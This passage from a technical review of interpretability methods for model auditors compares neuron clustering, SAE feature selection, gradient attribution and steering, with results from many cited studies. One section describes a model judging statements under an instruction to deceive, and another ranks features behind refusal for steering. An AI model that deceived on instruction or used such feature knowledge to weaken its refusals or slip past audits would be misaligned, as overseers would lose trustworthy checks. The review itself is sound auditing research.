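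Nine of the 24 groups met this standard. Six were too small to qualify. Of the other nine, five did more damage than every random group but caused drops of less than a point, and four did not clearly differ from random groups. The largest drop, 18.7 points, came from removing a group with a quarter of the first layer's neurons, compared with an average of 0.4 points for random groups of that size.

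In this one network, belonging to a sizeable cluster was a fairly good sign of an effect, but the clustering did not predict how large the effect would be. Removing another group with a quarter of the first layer's neurons lowered performance by only 5.5 points.

The effect of removing a group also depended on which other groups were missing. Removing one second-layer group lowered performance by 3.5 points on its own, by a further 14.6 points when a certain first-layer group was already gone, and by only 0.2 when a different one was. Removing groups one at a time would have revealed neither interaction. Filan and colleagues conjectured that a result like the 0.2 means the later group gets all its useful information from the earlier one. They also cautioned that their method showed almost nothing about what each group does, and that treating it as real transparency could create "an invalid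 sense of assurance".

### Grouping by weights or by activations

The same team replaced this paper with two later ones. In one, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) asked whether an auditor would find better clusters with recorded activations. In their alternative graph, the strength of the link between two neurons was the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. They also studied larger networks, including some trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

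They removed each cluster one layer at a time, compared the damage with that from 19 random groups, and summarised the results in two ways. The first summary tests whether unusually many clusters rank near the top. It takes each cluster's percentile p among the random groups, where a low p means more damage, and averages −log p. Chance gives 0.98. The second compares the damage x from a cluster with the mean damage μ from random groups, using 2x/(x + μ), and averages this over the clusters. A value of 1 means that the typical cluster matters no more than a random group. These are the results when they clustered each network as a whole:

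| Network and images | Top-ranking clusters: weights | Top-ranking clusters: activations | Typical cluster: weights | Typical cluster: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

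Clustering by weights did better than clustering by activations in four of the five networks on the first summary. When Hod and colleagues clustered each layer separately, they found mixed results and concluded that neither basis was clearly better. For image networks like these, an auditor who has only a weight file seems to lose little by not having activations.

The second summary is less encouraging because in three of the five networks, removing the typical weight-based cluster did less damage than removing a random group of the same size. The value of 0.68 corresponds to roughly half the damage. Both summaries can be right because a few clusters matter a great deal while many others matter less than average. In such a network, an auditor who called every cluster important would be wrong about most of them, but one who ablated every cluster would find more important groups than one who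 ablated random groups of neurons. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for this kind of screening.

The clusters also didn't match the categories the networks had learned. Removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly across image classes than removing a random group of neurons did. But a single synthetic image could often activate a whole cluster strongly, which suggests that its neurons respond to related visual features.

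### Features that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, applied spectral clustering twice to about 16,000 SAE features from a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The first clustering used only how often two features were active in the same 256-token stretch of text, and the second used only the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

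Li and colleagues found that the two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled labels. This shows that the agreement is real, but it is a poor measure of how close the agreement is, since with 16,000 features even a loose match would be many standard deviations from chance. A group of features active mainly on code and mathematics appeared under every measure of co-occurrence they tried.

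With Li and colleagues' result, an auditor can predict from decoder directions which features tend to be active together. Li and colleagues ran no intervention, so they did not test whether removing the code cluster would harm the model's code more than its prose.

They also found that geometry can mislead. They were looking for pairs of words with the same relation, such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern. The vector from each country to its capital should point in about the same direction, but their first search found mostly noise. In the model's earliest activations, the strongest direction tracked word length. The expected pattern became much clearer once they removed such directions. An auditor who clusters raw activations might likewise group words by length and mistake the result for a grouping by meaning.

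### Which similarity measure finds the known mechanisms

Every clustering depends on a choice of similarity measure. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* (Mayner, Goodfire) compared ten measures on 20 small networks with known mechanisms. Parameter decomposition had already split the networks' weight matrices into many simple pieces, and the goal was to cluster pieces of the same mechanism together. The paper scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance.

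Mayner had predicted that the best measure would be Fisher cosine, which compares the directions in which two pieces push the network's output. It scored −0.01. Coactivation, which measures the extent to which two pieces matter on the same inputs, scored 0.99. The best of the other gradient-based measures, K-FAC, scored 0.25.

One likely reason is that two mechanisms can push the output in the same direction on different inputs. The angle between their effects is then zero, so Fisher cosine merges them, while coactivation can keep them apart. Mayner constructed such cases, and coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher cosine when the mechanisms' triggers were independent. But on a different set of 27 constructed networks, coactivation performed at chance and Fisher cosine scored 0.36, so an auditor can't assume the best measure on one set of models will work on another.

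Coactivation, the winning measure, isn't purely static either. It relies on estimates of whether a piece "matters" on an input, which the decomposition learns by switching pieces partly off and checking the output. These interventions provide information that a weight file doesn't contain.

Mayner then clustered the pieces of a language model with 67 million parameters and tested the clusters by ablation. The test prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which the model should continue with "her". Removing the clusters chosen through coactivation lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for those chosen through two gradient-based measures. With everything else switched off, the coactivation clusters restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability, and the gradient-based clusters restored almost none.

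Removing the coactivation clusters again had a larger effect when averaged over two sets of prompts, one on closing brackets and one on possessive pronouns. But it also disrupted unrelated text more, so part of the larger effect may come from removing parts that the model needs for nearly everything. Coactivation also did best on a broader test of how well the clusters preserved the model's predictions. A control measure that ignored direction came closer to it than either gradient-based measure did.

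### Six neurons behind "an"

Goodfire researchers have since found groups of neurons in a much larger model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and scored each feed-forward neuron on each prompt by

a = |h · ∂log p/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. This estimates, without an ablation, how much the prediction depends on the neuron. They joined neurons that repeatedly scored highly on the same prompts, clustered the resulting graph, and tested thousands of candidate groups by ablation on new prompts.

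One group has six neurons and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Zeroing the six shifted the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing. In the reverse test, the researchers kept these six and four others that score highly on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, about 86,000 in total. The median divergence was just 0.053. Because the six are redundant, removing any one of them did almost no damage, so an auditor who tested neurons one at a time would have dismissed them all.

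The six neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Filan and colleagues' graph joins only neurons in adjacent layers, so it would link few of these directly. In a transformer, a layer can affect distant later layers through the residual stream, so a weight-based clustering would have to account for those connections.

Small groups like this one account for a minority of the model's behaviour. Shilov and colleagues could explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. If an auditor's search finds no group for some behaviour, the model may still produce that behaviour through many neurons at once. The method also needs gradients and permission to run the model, so an auditor with only a weight file can't use it.

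### The jump between 9 and 10

Clusters of hidden states exist at every depth, so an auditor also has to choose where to look. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, recorded how six models represent the numbers from 4 to 20 and measured the cosine distance between every pair. If a model represented only magnitude, the distance between x and y should follow |log x − log y|. Cacioli compared this formula with one that adds a constant when one number has one digit and the other has two.

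The second formula fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis range. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere, and there was no such jump at 15. The hidden states therefore form two groups, one for each digit count.

The grouping had some connection with behaviour. Five of the six models were more confident about which of two numbers was larger when the numbers lay on opposite sides of the boundary. But only two models could reliably identify which side of the boundary a number was on, and across all six, the sharpness of these answers had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the strength of the grouping. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

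Cacioli tested the grouping causally in one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. At each layer, Cacioli took a direction from a probe trained to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers. Cacioli then added multiples of this direction while the model compared two numbers, and recorded the change in the model's confidence, measured as the gap between the output scores of the two possible answers. Cacioli calls this activation patching, but it is steering under this report's definitions.

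| Layer | Effect of the digit-count direction | Average effect of random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | −0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 (size only) | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 (size only) | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 (size only) | 0.001 | 12 |

The geometry was clearest near layer 23, where the effect was less than a tenth as large as at layer 5. At layer 16 it was about 34 times smaller than at layer 5, though the paper reports this drop as about 60-fold, which fits layer 27. The effect at layer 5 was itself modest compared with the model's usual confidence of around 8. The same concept raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8.

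Cacioli concludes that the late layers are "causally inert" for this comparison. The data support a weaker claim, because the size of the push probably changed with depth. Cacioli scaled the push by the norm of the probe's weights. Hidden states usually grow from layer to layer, and a probe needs smaller weights to separate larger states, so the late layers probably received a smaller push on a larger vector. The effects of random directions of the same length also shrank with depth. Relative to those effects, the effect of the digit-count direction was nearly as large at layer 23 as at layer 8, although its raw effects at the two layers differ by a factor of four.

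A companion study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), has a similar pattern and weakness. Cacioli steered models along a direction for numerical size. In Llama, this had 4.1 times the effect of steering along random directions at layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23, where the geometry was strongest. In Mistral 7B, the ratios were 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22, so the contrast between layers almost disappears, although the raw effect was about ten times smaller at layer 22.

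Cacioli acknowledges that pushing along one direction can't show that a layer makes no use of magnitude, since the layer may read it from several directions or in a non-linear way. The direction is also somewhat arbitrary, because the probe had 4,096 dimensions to fit only 26 numbers, and many different directions would have fitted perfectly.

The same study found orderly geometry for durations and distances, yet Llama and Mistral did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or distances was greater. The questions mixed units such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at converting units. Cacioli planned a single-unit version but did not run it.

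### Angles near the output

Late-layer geometry does matter in another experiment. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compares two ways of steering at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on simple calendar problems, such as which month comes four months after January.

The first intervention changed the input by adding, at the token for the starting month, the average state for another month minus the average state for the original one. This worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. The second intervention changed the answer at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its prediction. To change "May" to "June", for example, it added the average state on prompts answered "June" minus the average state on prompts answered "May". This worked mainly in the final third of the layers. The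 same pattern appeared for days of the week and hours on a clock.

Haim and McNamee then measured geometry on Wikipedia text. For pairs of tokens, they compared the angle between the hidden states with the KL divergence between the model's predictions. In the late layers, states separated by smaller angles led to more similar predictions. Ordinary straight-line distance did not track the predictions in this way. Since

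‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖cos θ,

distance depends on the norms as well as on the angle θ, so the norms must have been adding variation unrelated to the predictions. The exception was when every sequence ended in the same token, a full stop. Distance then tracked the predictions as well.

These are correlations from recorded activations, so Haim and McNamee returned to the calendar problems to test them. They gave the last token's state the average direction for another answer but kept its original norm. In the late layers, this moved the model towards the other answer. When they instead kept the state's direction and gave it the other answer's average norm, there was almost no effect at any depth. This second test may have been weak, because if the average norms for different months are nearly equal, the intervention hardly changed the state.

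We would also expect this result mathematically. For a hidden state h near the end of the model, the output scores are roughly W·h = ‖h‖ · W·ĥ, where W is the output matrix and ĥ is the direction of h. Increasing the norm multiplies every score by the same factor, so the highest score stays highest. These models also rescale the final state to a standard length before computing the scores, which removes most of the norm's remaining influence.

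### Picking the layer with the clearest clusters

The results of Cacioli and of Haim and McNamee are compatible because they concern different information at different tokens. Cacioli's direction came from the number tokens and described a property of the input. Haim and McNamee also found that steering input tokens loses its effect in the later layers. By then, attention has probably carried the information the model uses to the last token, so the number's state can keep a clear grouping that later computations do not use. The late-layer angles that gave control were at the last token and tracked the prediction.

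The depths don't match exactly. Input steering worked through about two-thirds of the layers in the calendar problems, while Cacioli's effect had collapsed by halfway through a model with the same number of layers. The different tasks, the shrinking push, or both may explain this.

An auditor might choose layer 23 because one-digit and two-digit numbers separate most clearly there. If they rely on geometry alone, they may report that the model compares numbers at that layer, although steering at layer 5 has about ten times the effect. If they steer only at layer 23, they may see a change of 0.058 and conclude that the model ignores digit count. If they want to control the model through this direction, they can't infer the sign of the effect at one layer from its sign at another.

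Steering the last token's hidden state from "May" to "June" at a late layer changes the answer regardless of how the model reached it, so this test can't reveal the method the model used. To find that out, an auditor has to steer the input tokens and the last token separately at several layers, and scale each intervention to the size of the hidden states at that layer.

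## Features found by correlation and what happens when they are changed

Cacioli's digit-count direction came from a probe trained for one chosen concept. An SAE instead gives an auditor thousands of ready-made features, and the auditor has to find the few that matter for a behaviour. Researchers usually look for features whose activity correlates with the behaviour, then steer or ablate them on the assumption that they also affect it.

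### Picking features from records

Suppose an auditor wants the features behind refusal. They run many prompts and record, for each one, the activation z of every feature and an outcome y, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. They can then rank the features by any of these statistics:

- the correlation between z and y
- the difference of class means, which compares z's average on refused and answered prompts
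- the probe coefficient, β = cov(z, y) / var(z), which is the slope of the straight line that best predicts y from z

All three are static and need only recorded activations and outcomes. Each scales the covariance of z and y differently. The slope equals the correlation times sd(y)/sd(z), so a feature that hardly varies can have a very large slope.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes selecting the k highest-scoring features as the usual practice, and reports that these were not the best features to steer with across several steering methods and tasks. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) examines 300 features chosen for how often they were active and how well they correlated with correct answers. Ablating them one at a time changed the model's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy)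 by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. The paper's own steering method, which doesn't rely on single features, improved calibration by more than 15 points.

Ablating one feature at a time can underestimate its role because, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out, an SAE may split a concept across several features, which are then redundant like the six neurons behind "an". But steering with 50 to 300 of the CORAL features together didn't help either, so splitting is probably not the whole explanation.

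Some researchers add a causal check. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tests whether crowding among decoder directions predicts steering, started with the 300 features whose activations differed most between two sets of prompts, then removed those with too little effect on the output. This left between 75 and 300 features, depending on the model and SAE, with all 300 remaining in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A static comparison of activations can therefore find features that have at least a small effect.

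### Two features and the word "Turkish"

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of the two kinds of evidence. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo, Li and Chen ranked features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores each feature's importance while allowing for correlations between features.

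Ablating the top-ranked feature moved the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature moved it to 0.403, although this changed the activations a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required FDFI to do worse than their method, so it only illustrates the problem.

Their own method uses the gradient, ∇F(h), which gives the rate at which the output F changes with each number in the activation h. If an intervention adds an edit u(h) to the activation, its first-order effect is

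α = average over prompts of u(h) · ∇F(h).

Steering uses the same vector u on every prompt, while ablation uses u(h) = −z·d, where z is the feature's activation and d is its decoder direction, so the edit is larger on prompts where the feature is more active. The gradient closely predicted both changes in the Turkish example.

### What the records leave open

Guo and colleagues prove that statistics computed from recorded activations and outputs generally can't determine α. For example, suppose a model has two internal numbers, x₁ and x₂, and an auditor records three prompts with activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1, 2 and 3. F = x₁ fits these records perfectly, and so does G = x₁ + 5x₂, because x₂ was zero every time.

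Every correlation, class mean and probe coefficient is the same under F and G, since the auditor computes them from the same records. But adding 1 to x₂ leaves the output unchanged under F and raises it by 5 under G. Under x₁ − 5x₂, which also fits the records, the same change lowers the output by 5. The records therefore don't determine whether changing x₂ has an effect, or the effect's sign or size. Adding 1 to x₁ raises the output by 1 under all three functions.

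The general result works the same way. Let V be the set of directions in which the recorded activations differ from one another, together with all combinations of those directions. Choose any vector w perpendicular to V and any recorded activation h₀, and define

F_w(h) = F(h) + w · (h − h₀).

The added term is zero on every recorded activation, so F_w and F fit the records equally well. But the first-order effect under F_w is α + ū · w, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, the auditor can choose w to give this effect any value. The full effect of the intervention also shifts by ū · w.

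In the experiments, the median share of a steering edit that lay outside V was above 99.9%. This was almost inevitable because Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than 11 prompts. Eleven activations can differ in at most ten independent directions, whereas these models have between 768 and 4,096 numbers at each token position. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions.

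The theorem also treats F as unknown. An auditor who can run the model can rule out F_w by computing a gradient.

### Why a probe's prediction misses

Even when the edit stays within V, a probe can predict the wrong effect. Guo and colleagues split its error into three parts. Let ρ be the change that a probe predicts, which is its coefficient times the average change in the score it reads. Let g be the average gradient. Finally, let v be the way the whole activation typically moves across the recorded prompts when the probe's score changes by that amount. Then

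ρ − α = (ρ − v·g) + (v − ū)·g − C,

where C is the average of (u(h) − ū) · (∇F(h) − g). The proof is short. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so α = ū·g + C. Subtracting this from ρ, then adding and subtracting v·g, gives the identity.

The term ρ − v·g, called the Stein residual, is the difference between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the average of the slopes at individual prompts. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and vary in every direction.

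The omitted-variable term, (v − ū)·g, arises because features vary together in the records, while an intervention changes only some of them. The term is zero if the edit matches the pattern in the records or if the output doesn't respond to the difference between them.

C is the covariance between the edit and the gradient across prompts. It is zero whenever the edit is the same on every prompt, as in steering. In ablation it can be large, because the edit depends on how active the feature is, and the model may be more sensitive on prompts where the feature is more active.

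Guo and colleagues give a small example of each, in which the other two terms are zero:

| Source of the gap | Recorded activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | First-order effect α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | x₁ and x₂ always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

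The last row also shows a limit of the framework. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe is right, and the gradient is off by a factor of two. The identity explains how far a probe is from the first-order effect, but the first-order effect only approximates what the intervention does.

### Four models and eleven tasks

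Guo and colleagues compared the predictions in practice on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a published SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, adding numbers and naming the last letter of a word. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

| Model | First-order steering effect as a share of the probe's prediction (median) | Correct sign for ablation: gradient | Correct sign for ablation: probe | Correlation with ablation effect: gradient | Correlation with ablation effect: probe |
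|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

For features chosen by FDFI, the probe typically overstated the first-order steering effect by a factor of 20 to 35. Noise in the probe coefficient could produce some of this gap. But when Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the two quantities were equal except for noise, the steering effect was typically 7% to 23% of the probe's estimate, and none of 20,000 simulations gave a ratio as low as the observed one.

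The signs are harder to interpret. For steering, the probe coefficient and the first-order effect had opposite signs in 22% to 36% of cases, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Of the 141 cases where both numbers clearly differed from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

For ablation, the probe gets the sign right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, mostly because the test counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts zero change for any feature that is active only at earlier tokens. In 213 of the 756 combinations of feature and task, the feature had a noticeable first-order effect but was never active at the last token.

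A probe that averages over all tokens mostly avoids this problem. It still overstated the effects, and its estimates differed in sign from the first-order effect in 16% to 54% of cases. The correlations in the table may therefore be a fairer measure of the probe's weakness than the sign counts.

Gradients were most accurate when the interventions were small. Guo and colleagues took the ten features per task with the largest probe coefficients and steered each by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. As predictions of the effect, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large, while the gradient was almost exactly right in the median case. The effect of such a small change is close to what a gradient measures by definition, and the median change in the answer's probability was less than a tenth of a percent.

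Steering at strengths that people might use is a harder test. When the step was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient still had the correct sign for at least 95% of the FDFI-selected features, compared with 65% to 83% for the probe. At five times that strength, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size for about two thirds or more of the features.

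The gradient's ranking of features also became less accurate as the steering step grew. At a step of one standard deviation, the gradient identified the feature with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 combinations at the highest recorded activation and in 5 at five times that level. Choosing at random would succeed in about three.

### Choosing on some prompts, ablating on others

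An auditor mostly needs to know whether a ranking would lead them to different features. Guo and colleagues had each rule select the same number of features, up to ten per task, and then ablated each set on prompts that the gradient rule had not used. The advantage in this table is in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability:

| Rule compared with the gradient | Combinations in which the gradient's set had the larger effect | Average advantage (95% interval) |
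|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 | 1.06 (0.37 to 2.30) |
| Correlation | 28 of 28 | 0.95 (0.29 to 2.15) |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 | 0.93 (0.28 to 2.12) |
| Difference of class means | 24 of 28 | 0.72 (0.06 to 1.80) |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | 0.49 (−0.18 to 1.44) |

(The rank test compares the order of a feature's activations on prompts with high and low outputs.)

The gradient's advantage over class means is not significant after correcting for five comparisons, and the interval for its advantage over FDFI includes zero. On Gemma 2 2B, both static rules did at least as well as the gradient. So the evidence against correlation and probe coefficients is much stronger than the evidence against static selection in general.

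In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the feature sets chosen by gradient moved the output by 2.17 standard deviations on average, while ablating the sets with the largest probe coefficients moved it by 0.03. The difference is striking, even though some advantage for the gradient was to be expected. The test measures the same quantity that the gradient rule is designed to maximise, only on new prompts. Guo and colleagues also designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and a larger effect isn't always more useful. The slope formula may explain the difference. It divides by the variance, which favours features that hardly vary, and ablating a feature that is rarely active changes little.

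### Gradients as a middle option

Computing gradients falls between static geometry and intervention. It requires running the model forwards and backwards, so recorded activations or a weight file alone aren't enough, but it doesn't change anything inside the model. An auditor whose agreement forbids changes to the model could therefore still use gradients, and a developer could compute them on its own servers and release only the scores.

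The main advantage of attribution patching is that it takes less compute than activation patching. It estimates the effects of all components on a prompt with one backward pass, while activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Guo and colleagues' analyses each took at most about two hours of GPU time per model.

The estimate is wrong when the model's response curves between the original activation and the edited one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of a change δ as

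true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where M is the output being measured and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. In the earlier example with output x²/4, the gradient at x = 2 is 1, so setting x to 0 should lower the output by 2. The curvature term adds back 1, which gives the correct answer of −1.

Zhang and Wang use the size of the curvature term relative to the first estimate as a reliability score. The score is 0.5 in this example, and a score near 1 means the estimate may have the wrong sign. They suggest screening every component with gradients and correcting only those with high scores. The correction takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. On Llama 3.1 8B, splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

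Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the edited component. When Zhang and Wang tried to correct the gradient estimates using only the component's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. An auditor therefore can't correct a gradient estimate by inspecting one component's activation function.

### Alignment with a truth probe

A gradient can also mislead an auditor who leaves out the size of the edit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B Instruct while it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. A probe direction w separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Removing w from the activations flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so w had a causal effect.

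They then asked which of 16,384 SAE features carried this effect. One ranking used alignment with the probe, |w · d|, where d is the decoder direction. Another used the average absolute gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 of each list had only 12 features in common, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.10. Tiwari and colleagues ablated sets of 16 features:

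| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Alignment combined with activation strength | 17.6% |
| High on both the alignment and gradient lists | 12.1% |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The gradient's poor result doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, because they multiplied the gradient by the edit. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, which can be large for a feature that is never active and so has no effect when ablated. Averaging absolute values also discards the sign, so one set may contain features whose effects cancel.

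The best method in the table was a static measurement that used no gradients, only the probe, the decoder directions and the recorded activations. It nearly matched the effect of removing the whole probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues fitted it on the same pool of statements they used for testing, but they fitted it to the probe's output, not to the model's answers. They accept that the failure was specific to alignment that ignores activation strength. These results come from one layer of one model.

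Ablation also didn't make the model honest. In a test of 800 statements, ablating 16 features from both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. An auditor who called these "honesty features" because the probe detects truth would have predicted the wrong result.

### The same feature in different contexts

A selection statistic can correctly identify features that matter without showing much about what each one does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features in Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The four tasks included copying a word from earlier in the prompt and completing a made-up rule. For every task and all three types of SAE, ablating the selected features together reduced accuracy more than ablating random features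 with similar activity. On one task, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine random ones cut it to 94%.

For each feature, Hoang and colleagues also compared the changes in the output scores across up to 64 contexts. Removing a feature always changes the activation along its decoder direction, but later layers can turn that change into different outputs. Only three of these 239 features pushed the output scores in one consistent direction, as did only 25 of 10,632 features linked to the countries of cities. Many of the others had no clear pattern under the thresholds used, so these counts depend partly on strict definitions. But a feature that helps to copy words has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and you can't tell which from its decoder direction.

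### A perfect match that never fires

In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so a failed intervention could mean that the SAE found the wrong direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) removes this uncertainty by using a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 input numbers into 8 with h = Wx, then rebuilds them with ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the true direction of one input. After training, the model represented 22 inputs well and dropped the other 10.

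Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on h and matched each true direction to the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign. A direction counted as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then ran causal tests to check whether the matched feature was active when its input was present, whether ablating the feature lowered that input's reconstruction, and whether steering with it raised the reconstruction.

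In the first audit, a good SAE that allowed four active features at a time recovered all 22 directions. Two of the matched SAE features were never active when the corresponding input was present, although their cosine similarities exceeded 0.9999. In a worse SAE that allowed 13 active features, 17 of the 22 matches were never active. The paper's abstract describes these as up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold, but in the detailed results only one of the 17 passed it. The others were poor matches, so the 77% figure isn't evidence against good geometric matches.

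The steering test initially had a sign error. The matching step ignored sign, so a decoder direction could point opposite to the true one, but the code still added a positive multiple of it. In a test case with a weight of −0.82, this pushed the reconstruction below zero, where the ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly zero. An auditor could easily have read this as proof that the feature had no causal role. Bal corrected the code to use the sign of the match.

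Bal then retrained both SAEs with settings that make the computation repeatable. The good SAE again recovered all 22 directions, with two inactive matches. The worse one recovered 18, whereas the same type of SAE had recovered only about 11% of the directions in the earlier runs. It had three inactive matches, with cosine similarities from 0.986 to 0.9995. Bal attributes the shift in recovery to training reaching different weights, but the shift is large enough that the exact rates deserve little confidence.

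All five inactive matches involved pairs of inputs that the toy model had stored in opposite directions. Inputs 1 and 8, for instance, had directions with a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the SAE used one feature for both. This kind of SAE passes on only positive activations, so the feature was active whenever input 1 was present and never for input 8. Ablating the feature had no effect on input 8 for that reason, but steering it with a negative sign raised input 8's reconstruction 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

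An auditor who tested only by ablation would conclude that this direction had nothing to do with input 8. One who tested only by steering would conclude that the SAE feature could be used to detect input 8, even though it would never activate on that input. The geometry gave reason for caution, since two inputs matched the same decoder direction with opposite signs. Reporting the absolute cosine similarity removes this sign information.

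Among active matches, higher cosine similarity went with a larger ablation effect on the target relative to other outputs. The correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of that effect was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the worse one. An auditor who doesn't know an SAE's quality therefore can't tell how far to trust a high cosine similarity.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts, a lower threshold of 0.5 and directions estimated from example prompts. Only seven concepts passed, and one of their matched features was never active when its concept was present. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Before naming a feature after its closest concept, an auditor can check which other concepts it matches and whether it is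 active when the concept appears. Both checks need only the decoder directions and recorded activations.

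## Crowding among feature directions as a forecast of steering

An auditor can also compare an SAE's decoder directions with one another instead of with known concepts. If someone has already trained an SAE on the model, this requires only the SAE's weight file, so the auditor doesn't have to run the model or even have its weights. Researchers have had partial success using the spacing of these directions to predict the effects of steering with a feature.

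A forecast would be useful because steering takes a lot of trial and error. If the coefficient α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. The right value differs between features, so people usually try several values for each. Side effects are also common. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering with SAE features caused more unintended changes than intended ones.

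### Why neighbours might matter

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan and colleagues use two measures of how crowded a feature f is, where v_f is its decoder direction:

- maximum cosine similarity, the largest value of cos(v_f, v_g) for any other feature g
- neighbour density, the average of cos(v_f, v_g) over the 50 features nearest to f

If a feature's three nearest neighbours have cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, its maximum is 0.6 and its density over those three is 0.4.

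Steering adds αv_f to the hidden state h. If all directions have length 1, the state's component along a neighbour v_g changes by

(h + αv_f)·v_g − h·v_g = α cos(v_f, v_g).

With α = 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, the neighbour's component rises by 2. Khan and colleagues reason that a crowded feature should need a smaller push than an isolated one if its neighbours also promote refusal.

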